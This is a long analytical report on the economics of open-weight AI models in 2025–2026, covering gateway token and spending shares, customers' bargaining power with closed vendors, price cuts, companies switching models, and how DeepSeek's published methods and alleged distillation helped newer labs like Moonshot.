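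Customers could also have made some of the savings without using open models, because many of the dominated models were old and their own vendors sold newer ones that were cheaper and better. Nagle and Yue also ran the reverse simulation, in which open models disappear and their users move to the cheapest closed model that is at least as good. Across the whole market, that would have cost those users $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. The direct savings from open models in 2025 were therefore fairly small, partly because few people used them and partly because closed vendors also sold cheap models. This estimate leaves out any effect of open models on closed prices.

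For the question of power, the $24.8 billion is probably most useful as a rough measure of how much customers were paying closed vendors for reasons other than test scores. Whether they paid because of good service or because they weren't paying attention to alternatives, an open release alone didn't remove the reason.

### The reversal of 2026

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs its own gateway and has published monthly figures since May 2026. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July. The August figures in the table come from two accounts of the next edition, Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

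| Month of 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | about 61% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |

In October, heise online (2026) reported that open models had passed 70 percent of Vercel's tokens for the first time. Vercel sometimes revises earlier months, and Kitson gives April's share as 13 percent, but a change of that size does not affect the trend.

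Traffic on OpenRouter moved in the same direction. Taboga found that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 64 percent of tokens there in January 2025, 62 percent in January 2026 and 23 percent by late July 2026.

The four labs' traffic on OpenRouter still nearly tripled, from 4.61 trillion tokens a week in January 2026 to 13.19 trillion in July, even though their share fell sharply. All other traffic, which includes closed models from smaller companies as well as open models, grew more than fifteenfold over the same six months, from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion. Taboga concludes that open models gained share in a fast-growing market, while overall use of closed models did not decline.

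That is true of the four labs together, but Vercel's figures suggest that it isn't true of each one. Total traffic on Vercel's gateway grew by 59 percent in July, while Google's share fell from 24 percent to 10.7 percent, so Google's traffic shrank by almost 30 percent. Most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek, largely in personal assistants and other consumer products. Google had more low-priced, high-volume work than the other closed vendors. Anthropic's traffic grew by about half in the same month.

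Different open models drove the changes in volume and spending. Much of the volume came from DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which costs about a sixteenth of the gateway's average price and processed nearly a fifth of all tokens in July. Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and their sister models account for the whole rise in open models' share of spending that month. K3 and GLM 5.2 are built for agents, programs that work through a long task in many steps, and cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

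The best open models are no longer especially cheap. In 2025, open models cost about a sixth as much per token as closed ones, on average. By September 2026, according to Mozilla, the top open model cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on a widely used index.

### Why tokens and spending diverge

In August, open models processed 56 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and received 14 percent of the spending. Closed models processed the other 44 percent of tokens and received 86 percent of the spending, so a closed token cost nearly eight times as much as an open one on average.

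The quality ladder predicts that the closed vendor's share of spending will be larger than its share of use, because it sells to the buyers who care most about quality. But the gap on Vercel's gateway is much wider than in the worked example, where the closed model had 57 percent of use and 73 percent of spending. One reason is that the ladder assumes every buyer uses the same amount. Real customers buy very different amounts, and the tasks that consume the most tokens are often ones where a mediocre answer is fine. A shopping app that tags ten million product photos a day uses far more tokens than a programmer who asks an agent to repair a payment system, but the programmer will pay much more for each token.

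Vercel's explanation is that customers first decide how good a model the task requires and then choose the cheapest one that qualifies. The June data fit this fairly well. Consumer products used 43 percent of the tokens but accounted for 26 percent of the spending, compared with 46 percent of tokens and 60 percent of spending for business products, and 5 percent of tokens and 14 percent of spending for back-office agents. Demirer and colleagues found something similar on OpenRouter a year earlier, when roleplay and translation ran mostly on weaker models and programming ran on models close to the frontier.

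Sorting by task doesn't fully explain the split, though, because it also appears within coding alone. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens that Vercel's customers used for coding agents, while Anthropic collected more than four fifths of the money. Customers may be sorting within coding too, since it includes both hard and easy jobs. Or some may be paying for Anthropic's models out of habit, as Nagle and Yue suspected of many customers in 2025. Vercel's figures don't show which explanation is right.

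Cutting the price of already cheap tokens also adds little revenue. Demirer and colleagues tentatively estimated that when a host cuts its price for a model by 10 percent, the number of tokens it sells for that model rises by slightly more than 10 percent, so its revenue stays about the same.

Closed vendors sell cheap tokens too. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs a sixth of Vercel's average price per token and accounted for 85 percent of the volume that OpenAI added in July. The average price of an OpenAI token fell by 42 percent that month, a drop that required no change to list prices. Anthropic sells no model that cheap, which partly explains why its share of spending is far above its share of tokens.

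Between June and July, token usage on Vercel's gateway became less concentrated, while spending became slightly more concentrated. Based on the shares Vercel publishes for the largest developers, the estimated Herfindahl-Hirschman index for tokens fell from 2,200–2,350 to 1,750–2,050, equivalent to a change from about four and a half equal firms to about five. The ranges depend on how the smaller developers divide the remainder. The index for spending rose from around 4,200 to at least 4,400, equivalent to just over two equal firms.

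Customers on the gateway spent about 46 percent more on Anthropic's models in July than in June, even though open models had their best month yet. Total spending on the gateway grew by 37 percent, and Anthropic's share of it also grew. Part of the increase was a recovery, because US export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for most of June.

Open developers' share of the profit is probably even lower than their 14 percent share of spending, because much of the price of an open token goes on chips and electricity, and little is left over if hosts compete as they do in the quality ladder. Some open developers do have real sales, however; Moonshot reportedly had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026, before it released K3.

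### What the gateways miss

Most AI use doesn't pass through a gateway. ChatGPT subscribers use OpenAI's service directly, and large companies often sign contracts with a vendor. Nagle and Yue assumed in their estimates for 2025 that only a fifth of OpenAI's revenue came from selling access to developers, which is the business that gateways sample. On that assumption, gateway data leave out most of the revenue of OpenAI, the largest closed vendor.

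They also leave out much of the use of open models. Nobody's figures include a hospital that runs a model on its own servers, or a company that rents dedicated machines for a model it has customised. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that the inference provider Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customised models alone. At that rate, Fireworks handles almost five times as many tokens in a week on these models as all of OpenRouter did in a week in late July. Lambert, who maintains a public collection of data on open models, calls all existing measures of their adoption "incredibly imprecise".

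The customers that gateways do attract are unusually willing to switch models. Vercel's customers can do so by editing one line of code. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five moved at least a quarter of their traffic from one model to another. The first edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reported that customers showed no loyalty to particular developers of open models. Cawley (2026), *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported that by November the half-life of a model on the gateway was six weeks and most traffic went to models less than two months old. By contrast, most firms in Demirer and colleagues' study stuck to one model.

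Nagle and Yue argued that this bias strengthened their result. If even the people who sign up for a gateway neglected open models, everyone else presumably neglected them more. The same reasoning weakens the 2026 results. If gateway customers are the first to move to open models, the open share among companies that buy directly from a vendor may be much lower than the 70 percent of tokens on Vercel's gateway.

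The data-management company Databricks publishes a similar index based on the traffic of thousands of enterprises, but its comparison of open and closed models covers only the models it hosts itself. It excludes requests that customers send to outside vendors through Databricks' gateway. If most of those requests go to closed models, the index overstates the open share. Both companies also have a commercial interest in showing that customers use many models, because such customers have more need of a gateway.

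Some of Vercel's choices understate open models' share. Its open share counts only four Chinese developers that serve their own models, so it leaves out Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and any copy of Kimi that another company hosts. Vercel also values every request at the developer's list price. If large customers negotiate discounts from closed vendors, those vendors' real share of spending is lower than the published one.

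A few heavy users may also account for much of the change in open models' token share. In June, open models processed 29 percent of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production. Taboga mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. A few such switches could change open models' share of a gateway's tokens by several points, even if most of its customers changed nothing.

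## Do open models give customers bargaining power over closed-model vendors?

A customer can gain from an open model without using it, because a closed vendor has a reason to charge less if the customer could switch. The open model is the customer's outside option, which is economists' term for what a party can get without a deal. Its value depends on how well the model does the customer's own work and how much it would cost to switch.

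### A worked negotiation

Suppose a year's access to a closed model is worth 100 to an insurer and costs the vendor 20 to provide, so a deal creates a gain of 80. If neither side has an alternative and they split the gain evenly, the price is 60 and each side gains 40.

Then a developer publishes an open model that also reads insurance claims, though less accurately. It would be worth 45 to the insurer after the costs of running it and reworking the insurer's software. How far the closed model's price falls depends on whether the insurer can use the open model while still negotiating.

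If it can, the standard calculation comes from the mathematician John Nash. Each side keeps what it would have without a deal, and they split what the deal adds equally. The insurer would have 45 without a deal, so the closed model adds 80 − 45 = 35. The insurer gets half of that, 17.5, on top of its 45, for a total of 62.5. Access is worth 100 to the insurer, so it pays 100 − 62.5 = 37.5.

But perhaps the insurer can adopt the open model only by ending negotiations with the vendor for good. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that such an alternative affects the price only if leaving is better for the insurer than the deal it would otherwise get. It does not serve as a starting point for the split. The even split gives the insurer 40 and leaving would give it 45, so the vendor lowers the price to 55, just enough to keep the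 insurer.

| Value of the open model to the insurer | Price if the insurer can use it during talks | Price if it is only a threat to leave |
|---|---|---|
| None available | 60 | 60 |
| 15 | 52.5 | 60 |
| 45 | 37.5 | 55 |
| 60 | 30 | 40 |

The row for 15 shows the same open model with switching costs 30 higher. An insurer that can only threaten to leave then gets no discount, because the vendor knows it won't leave. Open models could improve for years without affecting what such a customer pays, then start to affect it quite suddenly once leaving is worth more than 40.

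The middle column describes a company that already runs an open model and could send it more work tomorrow. A company that would need six months of testing before switching is closer to the right-hand column. In the example with a value of 45, being ready to switch saves the insurer 17.5, even if it never switches.

A rival closed vendor is an outside option too. If another lab has offered the insurer a deal worth 50, and the insurer could accept it just as quickly, an open model worth 45 adds no bargaining power (unless the rival made such a good offer because of open models). This makes it hard to attribute any particular discount to open weights. Many customers also pay the list price without negotiating, so they gain only if the vendor cuts it for everyone.

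### Do list prices fall after open releases?

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) says that each major open release triggers measurable price cuts by closed competitors. This would answer much of the question, but Du mentions it only in half a sentence on competition policy and doesn't test it. A test would compare closed models' prices before and after each open release, ideally separating models that had a close open substitute from those that didn't. Du's 62 hand-compiled price records, covering seven developers over almost six years, are probably too few for this.

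Du tests whether the overall trend in prices changed and finds a break in May 2024. That month DeepSeek launched a model at $0.14 per million tokens, but OpenAI also launched GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's original price, and the test can't separate the effects of the two launches. Du also chose the break date by searching for the strongest result, but reported a p-value, 0.005, that is valid only for a date fixed in advance, so the evidence for any break is weaker than it looks.

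The most striking example in the paper is DeepSeek's open reasoning model R1, which cost $0.55 per million input tokens in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. By Du's measure, reasoning models went from 83 times the price of ordinary models to half their price within two quarters, but the price Du uses for the last quarter is R1's own. In the following quarter, OpenAI charged $10 for its next reasoning model, o3, a third less than for o1, and the ratio rose to 23.

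Du also reports that the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and concludes that the market is correcting itself. Du had no sales data and estimated market shares from proxies. The 13 percent estimate for DeepSeek is hard to accept as a share of spending, because all open models together earned about 4 percent of OpenRouter's revenue in mid-2025. Du calls 2,086 "moderately concentrated", but it is still highly concentrated by the current US threshold.

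Du estimates that the price of cheap models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models about every 1.5 years, while flagship prices show almost no steady decline. One would expect this pattern if customers have good alternatives for easy work but poor ones for hard work. However, Du sorts models partly by price, with flagships above $5 per million tokens, so a flagship whose price fell below that might drop out of the group.

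### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI's price cuts on 30 July 2026 show the same pattern within a single price list. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80 percent cut for Luna, the company's cheapest current model, a 20 percent cut for the mid-range Terra, and no cut for Sol, the most capable. All three had launched only three weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

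OpenAI said it was passing on efficiency gains. It quantified a 20 percent fall in the cost of serving the model and an improvement of more than 15 percent in generating tokens. Even if these add up in full, cost per token falls by about 30 percent, which would have taken Luna's input price from $1.00 to about $0.70 per million tokens. OpenAI cut it to $0.20. The rest of the cut must come from savings that OpenAI didn't quantify, a thinner margin, or a launch price that was too high. Efficiency also doesn't explain why Sol's price stayed at $5, even though Sol's own work on the software produced those gains.

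Competition explains the pattern better. Luna's rivals included DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which cost about 28 cents per million output tokens, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). Luna cost $6 before the cut and $1.20 after it. A vendor with several models can limit price cuts to the ones that face competition, so customers with hard tasks gain little from open models that compete for easy ones.

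However, some of the competition came from other closed vendors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was considering cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them. Anthropic then launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode* suggested Chinese price pressure as a likely cause of the Luna cut, but noted that Microsoft was promoting its own models as cheaper than OpenAI's.

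The same thing happened in September. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI promoted Grok 4.7's price at launch but lost much of its price advantage within 24 hours. By then, OpenAI had released models that cost its top business customers half as much as their predecessors, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. All of these are closed models. Mills thinks open-weight competitors made the labs pay more attention to cost, but adds that labs have long cut the prices of older models and sold smaller, cheaper versions of new ones.

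Cheaper hardware seems to explain little of the longer decline. Du attributes −0.9 percent of the fall in costs to graphics chips and nearly all of it to better software and model design. But Du infers the software and design share as a residual, the part that the measured inputs don't explain. If competition led vendors to accept lower margins, that could appear in the residual as technical progress.

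Open models may also have helped technical progress spread faster, since anyone can study a published design. Rivalry among closed labs could have produced most of the 2026 price cuts by itself, and open models probably deepened the cuts for cheaper models. Business customers seem to hold a similar view. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a September conference credited both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI for keeping their costs under control.

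### Has the price gap narrowed?

The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found no measurable convergence between open and closed models' prices since 2023. The median closed model costs 5.6 times as much as the median open one. One might expect prices to converge if open models forced closed vendors to match them.

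This is weak evidence against bargaining power. The estimate is so imprecise that the gap could be widening by 29 percent a year or shrinking by almost half. The analysis also doesn't adjust for quality, uses prices from a single day in November 2026, and sorts models by when OpenRouter listed them. If a vendor halved the price of a 2024 model in 2025 because an open rival appeared, the data contain only the lower price. A stable price ratio could even occur under strong pressure, if open models became cheaper and closed-model vendors cut their prices in response.

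Prices for the best models have moved much closer together, partly because open developers now charge more. B360's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026) noted in August that some Chinese AI companies were raising their prices while American labs cut theirs. Moonshot priced Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison points out that this is the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Claude Opus 5.5. A customer choosing between K3.1 Pro and Sol could not credibly threaten to leave over the list price unless another host sold the open model for less.

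### Companies that moved their work

AT&T, the American telecom company, is the best-documented case. *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that open models handled 20 percent of AT&T's AI use in May and 40 percent by September. The company plans to reach 70 percent within a year, according to a Financial Times article summarised in 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). AT&T used to send its customer-service and call-transcription work to Anthropic and OpenAI, but now runs much of it on customised American open models such as Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron.

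AT&T's managers have given several figures for the savings, which apply to particular uses rather than to the whole AI bill. Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* reports savings of 80 to 90 percent in certain applications. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, writes that AT&T cut its AI bill by 56 percent, but the passage he quotes is about the cost of some advanced tasks, which fell by as much as 56 percent with a 2 percent loss of quality. The total bill has stayed roughly flat while use grew from 8 billion tokens a day to 45 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy*. AT&T also plans to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat in the coming years, so the two vendors stand to lose growth more than existing sales.

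In January, the dating service Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, said he didn't want to see another tenfold increase, and Tinder has begun sending some ordinary users' requests to open models. He thinks today's frontier models are good enough for about 90 percent of Tinder's tasks. If he is right, Tinder will have little reason to pay extra for frontier models for those tasks once open models match today's frontier models.

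Lindy went furthest, moving all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. The 25-person startup sells an AI assistant, and its AI costs had grown larger than its payroll. An American company hosts the DeepSeek model it uses. Lindy estimates that it saves about 90 percent on the work it moved. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*, chief executive Flo Crivello said he would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices. That was a plain offer to bargain, but there is no report that Anthropic responded with a lower price.

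Having an alternative model can make a large difference to a customer's margins. Model costs pushed the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, from about 50 percent to minus 50 percent by June, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3.

Some of these savings were available without open weights. Uber, which has also moved some work to open models, found that a code review cost $2.50 on the most expensive frontier model, $0.50 on the cheapest one and $0.30 on the most expensive open model. Switching from the most expensive closed model to the cheapest saves 80 percent and switching to that open model saves 88 percent, so the open model is only a slightly better fallback on price.

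### Companies that won better terms

Far fewer reports describe a customer that stayed with a closed vendor and got a better deal because it could have left. 金融界's *开源模型逼AI巨头打补贴战，OpenAI和Anthropic高估值承压* (2026), a short wire item, reports that one vendor gave the customer-service company Pylon about $1.6 million in free tokens this year, plus several months of unlimited use. It attributes such subsidies to open-weight competition, but doesn't name the vendor or say whether Pylon had threatened to switch. The vendor might have made the same offer to win over a promising young company even without competition from open models.

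Fierce Network's *AT&T's AI advice* describes bargaining power as the practical benefit of AT&T's ability to run several models on several kinds of chip. The inference is sensible, but the article gives no example of a discount. Customers and vendors usually keep negotiated prices secret, while companies like to publicise their own savings, so the public record probably understates how often a threat to switch models works, and it doesn't show how large the concessions are.

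Known discounts often come with conditions. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's discount war with Microsoft sparks enterprise shakeup as partners become rivals* describes how OpenAI offered 10 to 20 percent off ChatGPT subscriptions to business customers that agreed to buy more of its products or commit to more use. OpenAI was competing with Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's technology. A customer that accepts such an offer pays less now but will find it harder to switch vendors, so it may have less bargaining power when the contract is up for renewal.

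Vendors have sometimes given customers worse terms even though open models were available. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic stopped including tokens in its business subscriptions and dropped a packaged discount of 10 to 15 percent on programmatic access, according to Redress Compliance's *GenAI competitive bid timing two vendor race* (2026). It also cut the subscription price to $20 per user, so light users may have paid less overall. NPI's *Why the best AI discount right now isn't on a price sheet* claims that vendors were making real concessions in 2026, but only to buyers that could measure their costs and move work elsewhere. Both firms sell negotiating advice, so they have a reason to stress preparation, though the worked example supports them on this point.

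A customer's size also gives it bargaining power, whether or not it can switch to an open model. Two customers provided about a fifth of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*. Either could presumably get Anthropic's attention by threatening to leave for any competitor, open or closed. Closed vendors can still grow quickly under pressure from open models, as Anthropic did when its third-quarter revenue rose 45 percent from the quarter before.

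### What makes switching costly

Much of the work of switching is finding out whether the new model is good enough. Lindy compared the models on stored examples, tried several hosting companies and rewrote its prompts. It then let its own staff use the new version before moving customers over in stages. This took Škvorc weeks of engineering work (*Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, 2026). A few weeks of one engineer's time is trivial for a company that saves millions, but a company with a $20,000 AI bill might never save enough to cover the cost.

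Switching models partway through a task also carries a smaller cost. Vendors store text that a model has already processed and charge about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it, but a customer who switches loses this cache. Suppose a coding agent has built up 200,000 tokens of context on a closed model that costs $5 per million tokens. Reusing the context costs $0.10 per step. An open model at $1 per million would cost $0.20 for the first step, because it has to process the whole context again, and $0.02 for each later step if its host offers the same kind of discount. The open model becomes cheaper overall only at the third step. AT&T built its own routing software partly to account for this, so that it doesn't switch models during a long task to save money on a single request.

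Testing is less of a barrier to switching when a closed vendor replaces its model every few months, because the customer has to retest its software anyway and could test an open model at the same time. Contracts are a bigger obstacle, because a company that has committed to a minimum spend for three years saves nothing by sending its work elsewhere.

A company that runs the model itself also has to keep it working. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes*, mid-sized firms have to decide whether the savings and control justify this responsibility. They can avoid most of it by buying access to the model from an inference provider.

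### Buyers without a credible alternative

Open models give the least bargaining power to customers with the hardest tasks. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models can both do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but only closed models can do those that would take eight to twelve hours. Open models catch up within months, so the disadvantage is temporary for any given task. AT&T looks for closed-model uses that are more than a year old, on the theory that open models have caught up with them, and found that these account for about 25 percent of its tokens. But open models never catch up for a company that always needs the newest capabilities, and AT&T still uses the leading closed models for complex coding.

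A buyer that rules out Chinese models also has a weaker fallback. AT&T, for example, has studied them but doesn't use them. By Raschka's measure, as of early December the best American open model was almost twice as far behind the closed frontier as the best Chinese one. A closed-model vendor could therefore charge such a buyer more before switching became worthwhile.

Firms without engineers, such as a small accounting practice that pays for a chatbot subscription, can't run the tests that Lindy ran. They can still benefit if they buy software from a company that switches models for them, or if the vendor can't tell them apart from customers who might leave and cuts the price for everyone. How much of the saving an application company passes on depends on how much competition it faces. Lindy's users didn't have to think about which model they were using, so they had no particular reason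 to ask for a share of the saving.

Finally, some buyers need a supplier that will accept liability. Standard open-source licences disclaim all warranties, so a bank that downloads a model has nobody to sue if it misreads a loan document. A cloud company or inference provider could sell the bank a guarantee, but the added charge would make the open model a less attractive alternative. Strict rules about data can instead favour open models. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, won't send customer data to an outside frontier model and runs open models on private machines instead. Closed vendors can't win that work by cutting their prices, and Digital Realty has no need to bargain with them.

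## Have open releases let new companies reach the frontier?

Lindy could leave Anthropic only because DeepSeek had built a good enough alternative. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot existed before 2023, and by November 2026 Moonshot had an open model about two months behind the closed frontier. Both companies learned a lot from other people's published work, so open releases may have made their entry possible.

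A company can build on somebody else's model in three ways, which save different costs. It can read about the methods and train its own model from scratch. It can download published weights and train them further. Or it can ask another firm's model questions and train on the answers, which is called distillation. Distillation also works on closed models, so it doesn't require an open release.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3

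DeepSeek described its methods in unusual detail in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts, which means most of its layers contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Routers tend to overload some experts and leave others idle. Earlier designers penalised uneven loads during training, which made the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small bias to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowered the bias for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

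V3 also saves memory. A language model uses stored records of all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, and in a long conversation these records take up a lot of space. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses them. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which nobody had previously shown to work on such a large model.

A month later, DeepSeek published R1, a version of V3 trained to reason. During training, the model attempted each mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checked the answers, and the training algorithm reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes the other steps. The output of the first version, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek started with a set of worked examples, applied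 reinforcement learning, and then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, including the best of its own answers.

Moonshot acknowledged in its report *Kimi K2* (2025) that the design of K2, released in July 2025, resembles V3's. The K3 figures come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

| | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
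| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 93 |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 | 896 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 96 |
| Layers with multi-head latent attention | All | All | About a quarter |

Moonshot tested DeepSeek's design choices in small experiments and changed the ones that didn't help enough. It gave K2 48 times as many experts as the model uses at once, compared with 32 times for DeepSeek, and so reached the same accuracy with about 13 percent less computation. Doubling the number of attention heads, the parts of the model that look back at earlier tokens, improved K2's training score by only about 1 percent. It would also have increased the computation needed to run the model by 83 percent in a 128,000-token conversation, so Moonshot used half as many heads as DeepSeek. These changes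 were useful refinements of a design that DeepSeek had already paid to test at full scale.

Moonshot took other parts of K2 from other published work or developed them itself. It trained the model with Muon, a published algorithm that gets more out of each token of training text. At larger scales, Muon made some of the model's internal scores grow out of control. The usual remedy didn't work with multi-head latent attention, so Moonshot invented one that scales down the relevant weights whenever a score passes a threshold. Moonshot also had to assemble 15.5 trillion tokens of training text, because DeepSeek had published its methods but not its data. R1's influence on K2 is harder to trace, since Moonshot published its own work on reinforcement learning the same week R1 came out.

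K3 departs further from V3. Moonshot replaced the growing store of records in most layers with a fixed-size memory that the model keeps correcting. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) traces this method back through the published designs DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. The remaining layers still use DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had dropped by V4. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 uses a newer DeepSeek method. Moonshot has also released some of its own code for others to use, so the borrowing now goes in several directions.

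Published methods spare a newcomer some of the work of finding out what works. But the newcomer still has to buy chips and data and hire engineers, and a company with ten times the computing power can read the same papers. Moonshot AI claimed in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. But K3 also does more than three times as much computation per token, so Moonshot seems to have used the gain to build a bigger model. Google or OpenAI could presumably do the same with any technique they find in Moonshot's papers.

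### What the $5.576 million and $294,000 paid for

People often cite the $5.576 million training cost of DeepSeek's V3 as proof that frontier AI no longer needs much money. That figure assumes a rent of $2 an hour for 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the model to long documents took 119,000, and later training took 5,000.

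DeepSeek said this figure excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and any cost of owning the machines beyond the notional rent. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips at once. If each cost $30,000, buying them would have cost about $61 million, not including a building or a network. A company can avoid that expense by renting, if it can find a provider willing to rent it 2,048 linked chips for two months.

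The $294,000 covers only the step from V3 to R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training used 512 chips for 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, and preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is roughly 147,000 chip-hours, again priced at $2 each. It excludes the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out, and also DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Together, the V3 and R1 figures come to about $5.9 million.

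Experiments can easily cost more than the reported training run. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on a fully open 32-billion-parameter model, estimates that training the model cost $2.75 million at the same hourly rate, but warns that a single dollar figure leaves much out. To choose one fine-tuning setting, the Olmo team tried four values in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. These trials took nearly 37,000 chip-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek counted for all of V3's post-training.

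Even so, DeepSeek's training run for V3 looks cheap. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million in computing for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model, although he notes that DeepSeek's figures are mostly self-reported and that outside analysts have questioned them. Some of the difference comes from V3's design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. The publicly funded Swiss model Apertus learned from about as much text but uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million chip-hours for training Apertus, more than twice as many as for V3.

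The $5.576 million is probably closer to what a second company would pay to use DeepSeek's methods than to what DeepSeek paid to develop them. Pre-training Moonshot's K2 appears to have taken slightly less computation than pre-training V3, based on multiplying the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens. Moonshot could train a larger and better model with a similar amount of computation partly because it didn't have to repeat DeepSeek's failures.

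### Starting from someone else's weights

Downloading a model's weights saves far more. A Singaporean team adapted Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama to Southeast Asian languages in about 76,000 chip-hours. Training Apertus, a model of the same size, from scratch took nearly eighty times as many chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the Singaporean team's adaptation would cost about $150,000, which many universities could afford.

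A company that takes this route inherits most of the base model's knowledge and most of its gaps. It can make the model much better at a particular job, as Harvey did with Kimi K3 and legal work, and sometimes at reasoning in general. R1's extra training cost only about 5 percent as much as V3's and made a large difference. But DeepSeek could follow R1 with a better base model of its own, while a company that depends on downloads can't, and will struggle to get ahead of competitors who download the same model.

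Published weights give companies a cheap way to start selling AI products, but do little to help them build the most capable models. This is probably why the entrants nearest the frontier have trained their own base models.

### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models to improve their own models, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. According to Taboga, Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Those exchanges concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, also the areas where K3 later had its best reported results. Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar charge against DeepSeek to a US House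 committee.

Anthropic describes distillation as legitimate and widely used, and notes that AI companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But it objects to who was doing it and how they got access.

None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed covered the accusation, and as of October Moonshot had neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3. US officials also accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected that charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

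In 2025, responding to an earlier suspicion, DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It conceded that V3's training text, which came from the web, would have included some AI-generated material. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, couldn't rule out copying but thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's training method was good enough without it. DeepSeek's denial is compatible with Anthropic's accusation, which concerns Claude rather than OpenAI's models. No court or independent investigator has settled the matter.

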